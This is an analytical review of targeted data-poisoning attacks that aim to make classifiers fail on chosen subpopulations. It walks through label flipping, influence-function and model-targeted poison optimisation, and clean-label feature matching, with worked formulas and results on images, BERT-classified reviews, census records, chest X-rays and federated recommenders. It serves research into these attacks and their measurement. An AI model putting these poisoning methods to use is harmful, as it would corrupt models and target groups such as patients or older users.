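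Two experiments suggest that duplicate poisons do little to weaken an attack. The attack in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) adds its poisons one at a time. Adding two copies of each, while keeping the total number of poisons the same, lowered its success rate by at most 0.7% on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. In *Truth Serum* (2022), eight identical mislabeled copies of an example worked better than eight noisy, rotated or shifted versions. However, that attack is meant to expose private information about a single example, so it doesn't test how well copies cover a group. A victim can also easily remove copies. Deleting exact duplicates would reduce 100 draws from a pool of 50 to about 43 poisons, and would lower a poisoning rate of 2 to about 0.9.

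Bootstrap sampling is more useful for measuring the attack than for carrying it out. Each draw gives a different set of poisons, so a researcher can draw 20 sets, retrain the model on each and report the spread of the damage instead of one number. Keeping the network's random starting weights the same across runs would show how much of the spread comes from the choice of poisons.

A result at a single poisoning rate can be misleading. In the 2019 experiments, which averaged three trials, the target damage on the worst-hit cluster was 66% with 4/3 as many poisons as clean members, 92% with 5/3 as many, and 67% with twice as many. Jagielski and colleagues later attributed such dips to the irregular way neural networks train, because their models with convex losses, which have no false minima for training to get stuck in, never showed any. Chance could also explain much of the dip, especially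 since each figure is for whichever cluster was damaged most at that rate.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues made 900 attacks on 100 photographs of planes and ran each attack in eight trials with different starting weights. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of their trials.

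### A worked example with five neighbours

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't train any parameters, so the arithmetic of poisoning it is easy to follow. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) defines the classifier's prediction as the most frequent label in the multiset of labels of the $k$ closest training examples. A multiset counts repeated items separately, so each copy of a poison among those $k$ examples gets its own vote.

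Take $k=5$, and suppose that every clean example in the group has the right label and every poison has the same wrong one. Suppose also that the five neighbours of a new input are a random mix of clean examples and poisons. The group contains $\alpha$ poisons for each clean example, so each neighbour is a poison with probability

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

The classifier makes an error if at least three of the five are poisons, which has probability

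$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.5, $p$ is 1/3 and the result is 51/243, or about 21%. The result rises to 50% at a rate of 1 and about 79% at a rate of 2. On average, the classifier should get these shares of the group wrong. If the classifier made no mistakes on the group before the attack, these shares equal the target damage.

The number of neighbours changes how abruptly the group fails:

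| Neighbours | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| 25 | 4% | 50% | 96% |

Every poison does some damage when the classifier uses one neighbour, but with 25 neighbours the attack has very little effect until there are almost as many poisons as clean examples. At that point, the classifier gets nearly the whole group wrong.

If the attacker instead flips existing labels, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, $p$ equals the fraction $f$ of the group's labels that are flipped. With five neighbours, the attacker must then flip two thirds of the group's labels to reach 79%.

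### What random mixing hides

The attack described above takes its poisons from near the centroid instead of mixing them evenly into the group, and it draws some of them more than once. The table below shows approximately how each of these choices affects the share of errors for a group of 50 clean examples and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Placement of the poisons | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
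|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct, mixed evenly | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| Drawn with replacement from a pool of 50, mixed evenly | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| All distinct, only among the 25 members nearest the centroid | 25% | 40% | 47% |

Duplicates weaken the attack most at high rates. At a rate of 2, the 100 draws give only about 43 distinct poisons among the 50 clean examples. As you move outward from a new input, the next distinct training example is therefore a poison only 46% of the time, compared with two thirds if all 100 poisons were distinct. A duplicated poison may count for several votes, but a majority of five needs only three, so any more are wasted. At a rate of 0.5, most inputs have too few poisons nearby, and an extra copy sometimes completes the majority.

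Concentrating the poisons has a similar effect. With few poisons, the attacker does better by winning some of the neighbourhoods in half the group than by narrowly losing nearly all of them across the whole group. With many, the attacker easily wins the middle of the group, but the outer half has no poisons nearby, so the last row can never go above 50%. The safety margin that limits collateral damage therefore also limits target damage. The calculation ignores inputs on the border between the two halves. It also ignores correctly labeled examples just outside the group, which would protect members near the edge.

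Duplicates may help explain why the damage to fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 barely rose when the poisoning rate went from 1 to 2. If the pool is about the size of the group, doubling the rate adds mostly repeated images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same increase raised the damage to a fully fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from 13 points to 30 on the five worst-hit clusters of film reviews.

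The random-mixing calculation also treats every example's position as fixed, while poisons can change how a neural network represents its inputs. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies a model that uses a labeled table to predict the label of a new row. After an attacker added one row, the wrong label had a majority among the 25 nearest genuine rows for 643 of the 690 targets whose predictions flipped, and for 92 targets whose predictions didn't. So a vote among neighbours predicts this model's errors quite well. The attack didn't change the genuine rows or their labels, but on one dataset the average number of wrong-label neighbours was 1 without the attack and 22 for the flipped targets. The added row had evidently changed which rows the model treated as similar to the target. Counting poisons in a fixed neighbourhood misses this effect.

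Choosing positions carefully should do more damage than drawing them at random, but the best positions are hard to find, even for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld proved in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that computing the optimal insertion attack is NP-hard even when the classifier uses one neighbour and the attacker adds one example, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ihara Centurion and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a near-optimal set of label flips, but its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of dimensions.

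## Computing poisons instead of sampling them

Besides flipping labels, an attacker can alter the inputs or invent new ones, and calculate which poisons would do the most damage. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of classifier.

### The best single poison against nearest neighbours

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so an attacker can easily work out where to put a poison. Vartanian and colleagues draw a ball around each target, with a radius equal to the distance to its closest clean example. A wrongly labelled poison anywhere inside the ball becomes the target's nearest neighbour and changes its predicted label. If several balls overlap, one poison in the overlap changes the predicted labels of all their targets, so the best place for a single poison is where the most balls overlap.

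Suppose the training set has the cars from the earlier example, at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and the attacker wants the classifier to misclassify three new cars at 3, 4 and 5. Their closest training examples are 1, 2 and 1 away, so the balls run from 2 to 4, from 2 to 6 and from 4 to 6. A poison labeled "truck" at 3.5 changes the predictions for the cars at 3 and 4, and one at 4.5 changes those for the cars at 4 and 5. No single poison can change all three, because the balls around 3 and 5 don't overlap.

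If the classifier uses more neighbours, the attacker may need several copies of the poison. When it uses five and all five of a target's nearest neighbours have the right label, the attacker needs three copies, each closer to the target than the third-nearest clean example.

In one dimension you can find the largest overlap by eye. Vartanian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general by showing that any fast method for it would also solve a known hard problem. In that problem, lines connect some of the dots in a set, and the task is to find the largest group of dots with no line between any two. The researchers build a space with one dimension per dot and place balls in it for the dots and the lines, so that the point inside the most balls gives the answer.

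This proof relies on the number of dimensions growing with the problem. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, an older exact algorithm takes on the order of $n^{d+1}$ steps, which is manageable in two dimensions but not in the 784 dimensions of a small image of a handwritten digit. The proof also doesn't rule out attacks that are good but not optimal. Vartanian and colleagues search for one strong poison at a time under a time limit. Against a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with 10,000 training digits, ten poisons changed the predictions for more than half of 50 chosen targets. The attacker knew the whole training set, and the researchers scored the attack on those same 50 targets, so the result doesn't cover unseen members of a group.

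An attacker can target a tight group by placing a poison at its centroid. This poison only changes the predictions for members that are closer to it than to any clean example. If the group has many clean training examples, few members will meet that condition, so the attacker still needs many poisons.

### Following the gradient

Most neural networks don't look up training examples when they classify an input, so the attacker needs another way to predict what a poison will do. Jagielski and colleagues adapt influence functions, which Koh and Liang had used to attack individual inputs. The attacker starts with a flipped example $(x,t)$ and a stand-in model with parameters $\theta$. Write $\ell$ for the loss on one example. Adding the poison to the training data with a small weight $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by roughly $-\varepsilon H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x,t)$. The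 loss on a target $x^*$ with true label $y^*$ then rises at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x^*,y^*)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x,t)$$

To make the poison stronger, the attacker needs to know how this rate changes with the poison's pixels:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{I}=-\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x^*,y^*)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x,t)$$

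The term $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x^*,y^*)$ measures how much the target's loss changes when each parameter changes. To target a group, the attacker averages this term over the group's members in the auxiliary data. The term $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x,t)$ measures how much the poison's push on each parameter changes when a pixel changes. The Hessian, $H_\theta$, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current parameters. Its inverse, which appears between the two terms, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.

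The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction of $\nabla_x\mathcal{I}$, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. The pixels only have to stay between 0 and 255, so the poison doesn't have to look natural.

The Hessian is expensive to work with. For the 8,000 parameters of a last layer it has 64 million entries, and for the 134 million parameters of a fully fine-tuned VGG-16 it would have about 18 quadrillion. Koh and Liang's method avoids writing the table out, but the calculation is still slow. Jagielski and colleagues therefore also try a cheaper method, gradient optimization, which assumes that the victim takes only one training step after adding the poisons. The Hessian then drops out, as if it were the identity matrix:

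$$\nabla_x\mathcal{I}\approx-\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x^*,y^*)^\top\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;x,t)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and moving either by the same amount would raise the group's loss equally. If the training loss curves 100 times as sharply along one of them, the same push moves that parameter only a hundredth as far. The full formula therefore favors poisons that push the other parameter, while the simpler formula treats both as equally easy to move.

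Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on their face images, which come from a dataset called UTKFace. The figures below are the average target damage over ten chosen groups, in percentage points:

| Model | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Last layer only | Gradient optimization | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Last layer only | Influence functions | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
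| Fully fine-tuned | Label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| Fully fine-tuned | Gradient optimization | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

When the victim trains only the last layer, influence functions do much more damage than flipping. At a rate of 0.5, with a quarter of the poisons, they do about twice the damage that flipping does at a rate of 2. The attack ran for only 250 steps, an eighth of the number Koh and Liang used, so a longer run might have done more damage.

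Those 250 steps took 5.4 hours on average, while 50 steps of gradient optimization took about 40 seconds. That is roughly 78 seconds per step with the Hessian and 0.8 without it. An attacker poisoning one group can probably wait 5.4 hours, but trying 100 clusters and keeping the most vulnerable would take more than three weeks on the same machine.

On the fine-tuned model, gradient optimization took about 55 seconds but did less damage than the flipped examples it started from. Jagielski and colleagues cite other research in which influence functions worked poorly on deep networks, and reason that gradient optimization, which approximates them, should have the same weakness. They couldn't test influence functions directly because the first step hadn't finished after five minutes, which implied that each attack would take more than a day.

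Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning gives the victim and the stand-in different feature extractors, so pixels tuned to one may have little effect in the other. When the victim trains only the last layer, the attacker has the same fixed feature extractor and knows exactly how a change in pixels will change the features. Giving the attacker the victim's own parameters would help separate this mismatch from the failure of the approximation.

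Both methods need inputs that can change by small amounts. Jagielski and colleagues didn't try them on film reviews or census records, since there is no obvious way to change a word or a marital status by 1%.

### Choosing the poisoned model first

Influence functions start with a poison and predict its effect on the model. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* works in the other direction. The attacker chooses a target model, with parameters $\theta_p$, that already fails on the group, and then looks for poisons that will make the victim's training produce something close to it:

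1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data plus any poisons found so far.
2. Find the labeled input $(x,y)$ that maximizes $\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)$.
3. Add it to the poisons and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the largest difference in step 2 falls below a chosen threshold.

Step 2 finds the example that the current model fits worst compared with the target model. Training on it moves the current model toward the target. If the loss is convex and training suitably penalizes large parameters, the largest difference in loss between the two models is guaranteed to shrink toward zero at a rate of about $(\log T)/T$, where $T$ is the number of poisons.

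The guarantee is stronger when the target model fits the clean data well. In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers generated two target models that both misclassified about 16% of the test images. The first had a total loss of 5,428 on the clean data, and the attack needed 6,762 poisons to get close to it. The second had a loss of 4,642, and the attack needed 3,206 poisons to get equally close. A modest improvement in fit therefore more than halved the number of poisons needed.

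*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article, uses two-dimensional examples to show why the choice of target model matters. A good target model tilts the decision boundary to misclassify the group and leaves most other predictions unchanged. If the target model also makes mistakes elsewhere, the attacker wastes poisoning points on reproducing them.

This attacker is much stronger than the one who samples from auxiliary data, because they know the victim's training set and training procedure and can add any valid input with any label. The experiment used a class-balanced version of the census data, with 15,682 training records, and targeted low-income people in three clusters. The attack added poisons until a linear classifier misclassified every test member of the targeted group, which took between 1,179 and 1,649 poisons, or 7.5% to 10.5% of the training set.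 Random label flipping with the same number of poisons left accuracy on the groups between 2.8% and 31.4%.

Most of the damage here required no optimization. The researchers suggest that examples with flipped labels are already effective because they come from the group itself. They also note that 53 of the 57 census features are binary, which leaves little room to improve a poison by adjusting it. Images would leave more room for adjustment, but the guarantee doesn't cover deep image networks.

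### What the lower bound covers

The same paper gives a minimum number of poisons for reaching a particular target model. Let $S(\theta)$ be a model's total loss on the clean data, and let $\theta$ be any rival to the target. Leaving out the terms for the penalty on large parameters, the number of poisons $m$ must satisfy

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{S(\theta_p)-S(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]}$$

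The numerator is the target's disadvantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poison can reduce it. If the target's total loss is 500 higher than the rival's, and no single poison can reduce that gap by more than 2, the attacker needs at least 250 poisons. With fewer, the rival still has the lower total loss, so training won't end at the target. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker can use the highest one found.

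For support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, the lower bounds for the three census clusters were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863 poisons. The attack used 1,866, 2,097 and 2,163, or 12% to 16% more, so no attack could reach those particular models with many fewer poisons. On handwritten digits the gap was sometimes much wider, with 1,737 poisons against a bound of 874. The researchers give no bounds for logistic regression, because they could only approximate the maximum in the denominator.

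The minimum number of poisons needed to make the victim fail on the group can be lower than the bound, since many different models fail on that group and some take fewer poisons to reach. In the paper's comparison with label flipping, the researchers chose better target models and reduced a support vector machine's accuracy to 0% on what appear to be the same three clusters, using 1,252, 1,268 and 1,179 poisons. All three numbers are well below the bounds for the earlier target models.

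Rose and colleagues likewise write that the bound has "no direct interpretation" for the attacker's real goal. They generated target models with error rates on the group from 50% to 100% and kept the successful attack that used the fewest poisons. That number was usually close to the lowest bound among the models they tried. They conclude that trying more target models would probably help more than finding a better way to reach a given one.

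Neural networks are harder to attack in this way. The Model-Targeted paper also tested the attack on a three-layer network that distinguishes 1s from 7s, with all the 1s as the target group. Accuracy on the 1s fell by less than two points, even with more than half as many poisons as clean examples. The largest loss difference seemed to converge as intended, and the researchers don't know why the predictions changed so little.

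Restricting the search to real images from the group with wrong labels made the attack work. The attacker then calculates which real examples to mislabel instead of inventing new ones. This consistently beat flipping labels at random, though by less when the attacker didn't know the victim model's starting weights. Results were still erratic on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

### Matching a group without changing labels

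All these attacks let the attacker choose the poisons' labels. A clean-label attacker instead makes small changes to images from the class they want the classifier to predict. To make a model classify a car as a frog, for example, they alter photographs of frogs.

Bullseye Polytope, the attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, was designed for one target image but also has a mode for several. Let $\bar\phi_i$ be the average features of the known target images in stand-in network $i$. This average is called their mean embedding. The attacker starts with $k$ ordinary images $b_j$ and looks for altered versions $x_j$ that solve

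$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\;\sum_i\frac{\big\lVert\bar\phi_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar\phi_i\rVert^2}\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert x_j-b_j\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The formula brings the two averages close together, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel. The attacker uses several stand-in networks (18 in the main experiments) because poisons that match the targets in all of them are more likely to match them in the victim's network too.

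A linear last layer gives the average of its inputs the average of their scores. A classifier that learns to label all the altered frogs as frogs must therefore also put their average position on the frog side of the boundary with cars. If that position exactly matches the average of the known cars, at least one of those cars must be on the frog side too. The other car photographs, including unseen ones, are likely to be on that side only if they are close to the average.

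The earlier result of about 50% success on unseen angles came from five altered frogs in a training set of 500 images. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, using five known photographs instead of one still raised success by 12 percentage points. But the attacker knew which images had been used to train the victim's feature extractor. In a single-target test where the stand-in models were trained on none of those images, success fell to between 20% and 25%.

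The earlier attack on a bird species matches gradients instead of features, as described in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*. The attacker calculates how training on the known bird photographs with the wrong label would change the model, then alters correctly labeled images so that training on them changes it in a similar way.

Witches' Brew usually matches only the direction of this change. The newer method also matches its size, which matters because a classifier that already gets an image right learns little from it. The table shows the percentage of unseen bird photographs to which the poisoned networks gave the attacker's chosen label:

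| Network | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 14.5 | 50.7 |
| VGG11 | 47.5 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 37.5 | 65.3 |

The newer method's average of 62% is close to the 61.6 points of target damage that label flipping caused in the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters at a rate of 1. Flipping needed only about 180 poisons per cluster, compared with about 500 altered images here. However, those clusters were the most vulnerable of 100, and the victim had fine-tuned a pre-trained network, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that correct-looking labels don't prevent serious damage to a group.

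These poisons can work much better when the attacker knows the victim's architecture. In the tests on cars, poisons made with VGG11 succeeded against a VGG11 victim on 84% of unseen views, while poisons made with ResNet-18 succeeded against the same victim on only 17%.

For the bird experiment, the researchers also don't report how often an unpoisoned network would have given these birds the attacker's chosen label. That rate was at most about 1% for cars, but it may be different for birds. The researchers don't report errors on other species either. An attack that made the network misclassify birds in general could have the same success rate but would cause much more collateral damage.

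## How much damage is done, and to whom

Researchers who study subpopulation attacks test two models on the same data to make the comparisons missing from the bird experiment. The model $f$ is trained on clean data, and $f_p$ is trained with the poisons.

### Measuring the damage

For any set $S$ of test inputs, the estimated rise in error is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f_p(x)\neq y\big)-\mathbb{1}\big(f(x)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

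This gives the target damage if $S$ contains the test inputs that the filter function accepts, and the collateral damage if $S$ contains those that the filter function rejects.

Suppose 10,000 test images include 50 from the attacked group. The clean model gets 5 of the 50 wrong and the poisoned model gets 30 wrong, so the target damage is 25/50, or 50 percentage points. On the other 9,950 images, the number of mistakes rises from 995 to 1,095, so the collateral damage is about one percentage point.

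Both measures need test data that neither the attacker nor the victim has used. A large network can memorize a wrong label for one image without changing its predictions for similar images, so scoring the attack on the poisons would overstate the target damage. Scoring it on the victim's training examples would tend to understate both kinds of damage, because a network has often memorized their labels and classifies them correctly even when it fails on new inputs.

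Target damage is the rise in error, which is easy to confuse with the error itself. Jagielski and colleagues (2021) write in their introduction that 126 poisons induced "a classification error of 74%" on one CIFAR-10 group. In their results table, the target damage to the worst-hit cluster is 73.8 points at a poisoning rate of 1 and 74.2 points at a rate of 2, so 74% is the rise. If the clean model's error on that cluster was close to its overall error of 13.7%, the poisoned model misclassified about 88% of the cluster.

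Other researchers score attacks differently. Rose and colleagues count the share of a fixed set of points that receives a label chosen by the attacker, but don't subtract the share that would have received it without the attack. Gupta and colleagues subtract the clean model's errors and average over the randomness of training. A success rate of 60% and a target damage of 60 points can therefore describe attacks of different strength.

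### Results on photographs, faces, reviews and census records

The main experiments by Jagielski and colleagues use four datasets: CIFAR-10 photographs, UTKFace face images, UCI Adult census records, and IMDB film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. The test data share no examples with the victim's training data or the attacker's auxiliary data.

The researchers attacked both a small and a large model for CIFAR-10, faces and reviews. For CIFAR-10, the small model was a convolutional network trained from scratch, and the large one was a fully fine-tuned VGG-16. For faces, the small model was a VGG-16 with only its last layer trained. For reviews, they fine-tuned either all 12 blocks of the language model BERT or only its last block, adding a new classification layer in both cases. The census model was a network with ten hidden units.

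The table shows results for label flipping on clusters. Clean accuracy is a percentage, and the other figures are percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Target damage, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned VGG-16 | 86.3 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
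| Faces, VGG-16 last layer | 84.6 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Faces, fine-tuned VGG-16 | 96.3 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Reviews, BERT last block | 88.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, fine-tuned BERT | 91.3 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| Census records, small network | 83.7 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

These attacks use very little poisoned data. The five clusters in the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 row averaged about 181 training images each, so a poisoning rate of 1 adds about 0.7% to the 25,000 training images. Attacks on the fine-tuned face model used an average of 38 poisons in a training set of 7,000.

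The reviews were the hardest to attack. With only BERT's last block trained, even twice as many poisons as clean examples raised the error by six points. The fine-tuned model was more vulnerable, and its worst-hit cluster lost 50.6 points of accuracy at the same rate. Because training took so long, the researchers tested only a sample of the review clusters, chosen from those on which the model had low, medium and high confidence. They may have missed clusters that were easier to attack.

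### Counting the errors outside the group

An attack with a target damage of 61.6 points and a collateral damage of only 1.3 can still add more errors outside the group than inside it, because far more inputs lie outside. If the clusters make up the same share of the test data as of the training data, each of the five CIFAR-10 clusters has about 72 test images. The attack then adds about 45 errors inside the cluster and about 130 among the other 9,928 images. For the fine-tuned face model, it adds about 13 errors inside the cluster and 175 outside.

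Some of these outside errors may be unrelated to the poisons. The average collateral damage for BERT with only its last block trained was negative, so the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on reviews outside the attacked clusters. Retraining a model always changes some of its predictions, and a change in accuracy of a fraction of a point in either direction is unremarkable. The 2.9 points of collateral damage for faces are harder to explain by retraining alone.

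The attack's effect on overall accuracy also weakens the claim that it is stealthy. The clean face model got 3.7% of the 6,054 test images wrong. Adding roughly 190 errors nearly doubles the error rate, to about 6.8%. A victim who had trained a similar model before would probably notice, but one with nothing to compare it with might be satisfied with 93% accuracy.

### Annotated groups against clusters

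Jagielski and colleagues also ran label flipping on groups defined by annotations. These figures are again the target damage on the five worst-hit groups:

| Data and model | Groups | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VGG-16 last layer | Annotated | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Faces, VGG-16 last layer | Clusters | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Census records | Annotated | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
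| Census records | Clusters | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

The researchers conclude that attacks on clusters are nearly always more effective than attacks on annotated groups. That holds for the census records, but on faces the clusters clearly do better only at the highest poisoning rate. The comparison on faces also favors clusters because there were 100 of them and at most 20 annotated groups, so the "worst five" are a twentieth of the clusters but at least a quarter of the annotated groups. Picking the worst five from a longer list gives more extreme results even if the two kinds of group are equally easy to attack.

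The 2019 experiment by Jagielski and colleagues is a fairer test, because it compared 31 clusters with 35 annotated groups from the census data. With as many poisons as clean examples, the six worst-hit clusters lost 42.7 points on average, and the six worst-hit annotated groups lost 16.9, less than half as much. The advantage of clusters on this dataset is therefore probably real, although attacking them also caused more collateral damage, up to 2.4 points compared with 1.4.

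The 2019 paper also lists results for five individual clusters:

| Training examples in the cluster | Poisons | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 78 | 100% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 10 | 82.4% | 39.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 100% | 63.6% |
| 26 | 34 | 100% | 56.7% |
| 59 | 78 | 85.3% | 36.8% |

The paper's text gives the second cluster a starting accuracy of 100%, which would make the target damage 61 points, but its table gives 82.35%, which would make it 43 points. The table is more likely to be right, because 82.35% is 14 correct answers out of 17, and a cluster with 16 training examples would have about 17 test examples if the test set is nearly the same size as the training set.

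### What happens when only the worst groups count

With 17 test examples, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by about six percentage points. Many of the groups in the 2021 paper were also small. On faces, the worst-hit cluster for the last-layer model lost 22.2 points of accuracy at the two lower poisoning rates and 55.6 at the highest. These drops equal 2/9 and 5/9, so the cluster may have had only nine test images, although 18, 27 or 36 would also fit. Even with 36 images, an error rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Jagielski and colleagues report no margins of error in their tables.

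Selecting the worst groups after the test makes this problem larger. Suppose a researcher retrains a model without poisons, and the new model misclassifies 5% of inputs that the old one got right but corrects its errors on another 5%. The average damage across all groups is then zero. In a group with 35 test images, though, accuracy typically rises or falls by about five points. Among 100 such groups, the five with the largest drops will show an average "damage" of about 11 points.

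The same calculation gives seven or eight points for CIFAR-10, where the groups are larger, so chance can't explain the 61.6 points there. Chance matters much more for the weaker results. In this example, selection alone could produce the 9.4 points on faces at a poisoning rate of 0.5, although a model with only its last layer trained probably varies less from run to run than the example assumes. The 1.4 and 2.9 points on reviews are also too small to show much.

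As in the 2019 experiments, the worst-hit group can change with the poisoning rate. In the census data, the largest loss for any annotated group was 31.1 points at a rate of 0.5, 46.7 at a rate of 1 and 25.0 at a rate of 2. The group that lost 46.7 points must therefore have lost at least 21.7 fewer when it received twice as many poisons, so a single result is not a reliable measure of a group's vulnerability.

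An attacker has to choose a group before the victim trains the model, so the results for the worst-hit groups show the attacker's best case. The optimization experiments on faces give some idea of a less favorable case. On the last-layer model, label flipping at a rate of 2 did 12.2 points of damage to the ten groups chosen for those experiments, compared with 29.4 points for the ten worst-hit clusters. On the fine-tuned model, the figures were 31.8 and 40.5. The paper gives no average over all 100 clusters, which is the damage an attacker could expect from picking one at random.

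However, an attacker can do better than picking a group at random by testing the attack on several groups with a stand-in model and choosing the group on which that model fails most. How much of the gap this closes depends on whether the same groups are vulnerable in both the stand-in and the victim's model, and the published figures don't show whether they are.

Even the most successful attacks in the 2021 experiments left every group above 0% accuracy at a poisoning rate of 2. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* reports accuracy as low as 2.8% on one census cluster, but label flipping became gradually less effective as the group was enlarged.

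The main figure for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models seems sound for the most vulnerable clusters, but it doesn't describe a typical cluster. The figures for a single worst-hit group of faces or census records are too uncertain to compare with one another.

### Poisoning demographic groups

Some of the annotated groups are protected by anti-discrimination law. In the census data, Jagielski and colleagues targeted Black women whose education ended with high school. At a poisoning rate of 2, the model's accuracy on this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, a target damage of 14.7 points. The error rate nearly tripled, from 8.6% to 23.3%.

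The most vulnerable faces were those of people over 60 in the dataset's "Other" category, which includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. The model's accuracy in classifying their gender fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy for white people between 30 and 45 fell by 15.2 points when the attack targeted them. A fall from 100% to 60% could be two mistakes on five photographs, so the difference between the groups is a weaker finding than the attack's success on both. The model received only pixels, so it must have learned something about age and race for the errors to concentrate in these groups.

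In the 2019 experiment, five of the six most vulnerable annotated groups consisted of white men with little education, and the sixth of highly educated white women. The poisoned model predicted higher incomes for the men and lower incomes for the women. Jagielski and colleagues take this as a sign of bias toward white men and against women in the data. The direction of the errors is weak evidence for that, because an attacker who flips labels in a group of mostly low earners pushes its predicted incomes upward. Lower accuracy for a group also doesn't necessarily harm its members. A lender that used the poisoned model might give these men loans they would otherwise not get.

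The harm is easier to identify in medicine. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They chose a group by sex, age or both, and changed some of its "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" so that the network would miss the disease in that group. They tried rates from 5% to 100% in a dataset of 26,684 X-rays. This attack edits existing labels instead of adding examples.

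They measure a group's vulnerability with a number, $\nu$, which describes how steeply the gap between the group's miss rate and the overall miss rate grows as the attacker flips more labels. A value above zero means that the group falls further behind:

| Targeted group | ν |
|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 |
| Men | 3.59 |
| Age 0–20 | 3.85 |
| Age 60–80 | 2.54 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.94 |
| Boys and men, 0–20 | 3.16 |
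| Girls and women, 0–20 | −0.18 |

In the last row, the researchers targeted girls and young women, but the gap grew for boys and young men instead, with a $\nu$ of 1.99. The network evidently treated young patients as more alike than the attack assumed. Each subgroup is small, though, and the researchers warn that $\nu$ can be wrong for small groups, which is why they left out patients over 80.

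Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the poisoned networks on two collections of X-rays from other hospitals, with about 191,000 and 231,000 usable images, and the damage carried over. Attacks on women still had a $\nu$ of 3.18 and 3.12, and attacks on patients aged 60 to 80 barely weakened. Most of the experiments on photographs and census records did not test this, because their test data came from the same source as the training data.

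The researchers conclude that the attack can harm one group without affecting the overall model, but $\nu$ can't establish this because it compares each group with the overall rate. If one sex gets worse results, the other looks better by comparison, so the $\nu$ of −3.91 for men in the results for women doesn't mean that the network found more pneumonia in men. An attack on half the population is also hard to hide. If women made up 40% of pneumonia patients and the network went from missing 20% of them to missing 80%, the overall miss rate would rise by 24 points. The attack would be much less visible if the hospital checked the model on data with the same flipped labels, and the researchers did poison the validation data along with the training data.

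### Recent attacks

In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from classifiers to federated recommender systems. In these systems, each user's device trains on that user's own history and sends only proposed changes to the shared model, so the history stays private. The attacker runs a few fake users and sends harmful changes directly, without making poisoned examples. The target group is people who have interacted with certain items. For instance, an attacker who wants to promote a dietary supplement to older people could target users who have bought medication and canes.

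The experiments measured exposure, the share of users who get the promoted item in their top recommendations, among those who haven't already used it. They used two collections of film ratings from MovieLens and one of games from the Steam store. When the attacker controlled 0.1% to 0.2% of users, fewer than ten accounts in each dataset, every member of the target group saw the promoted items.

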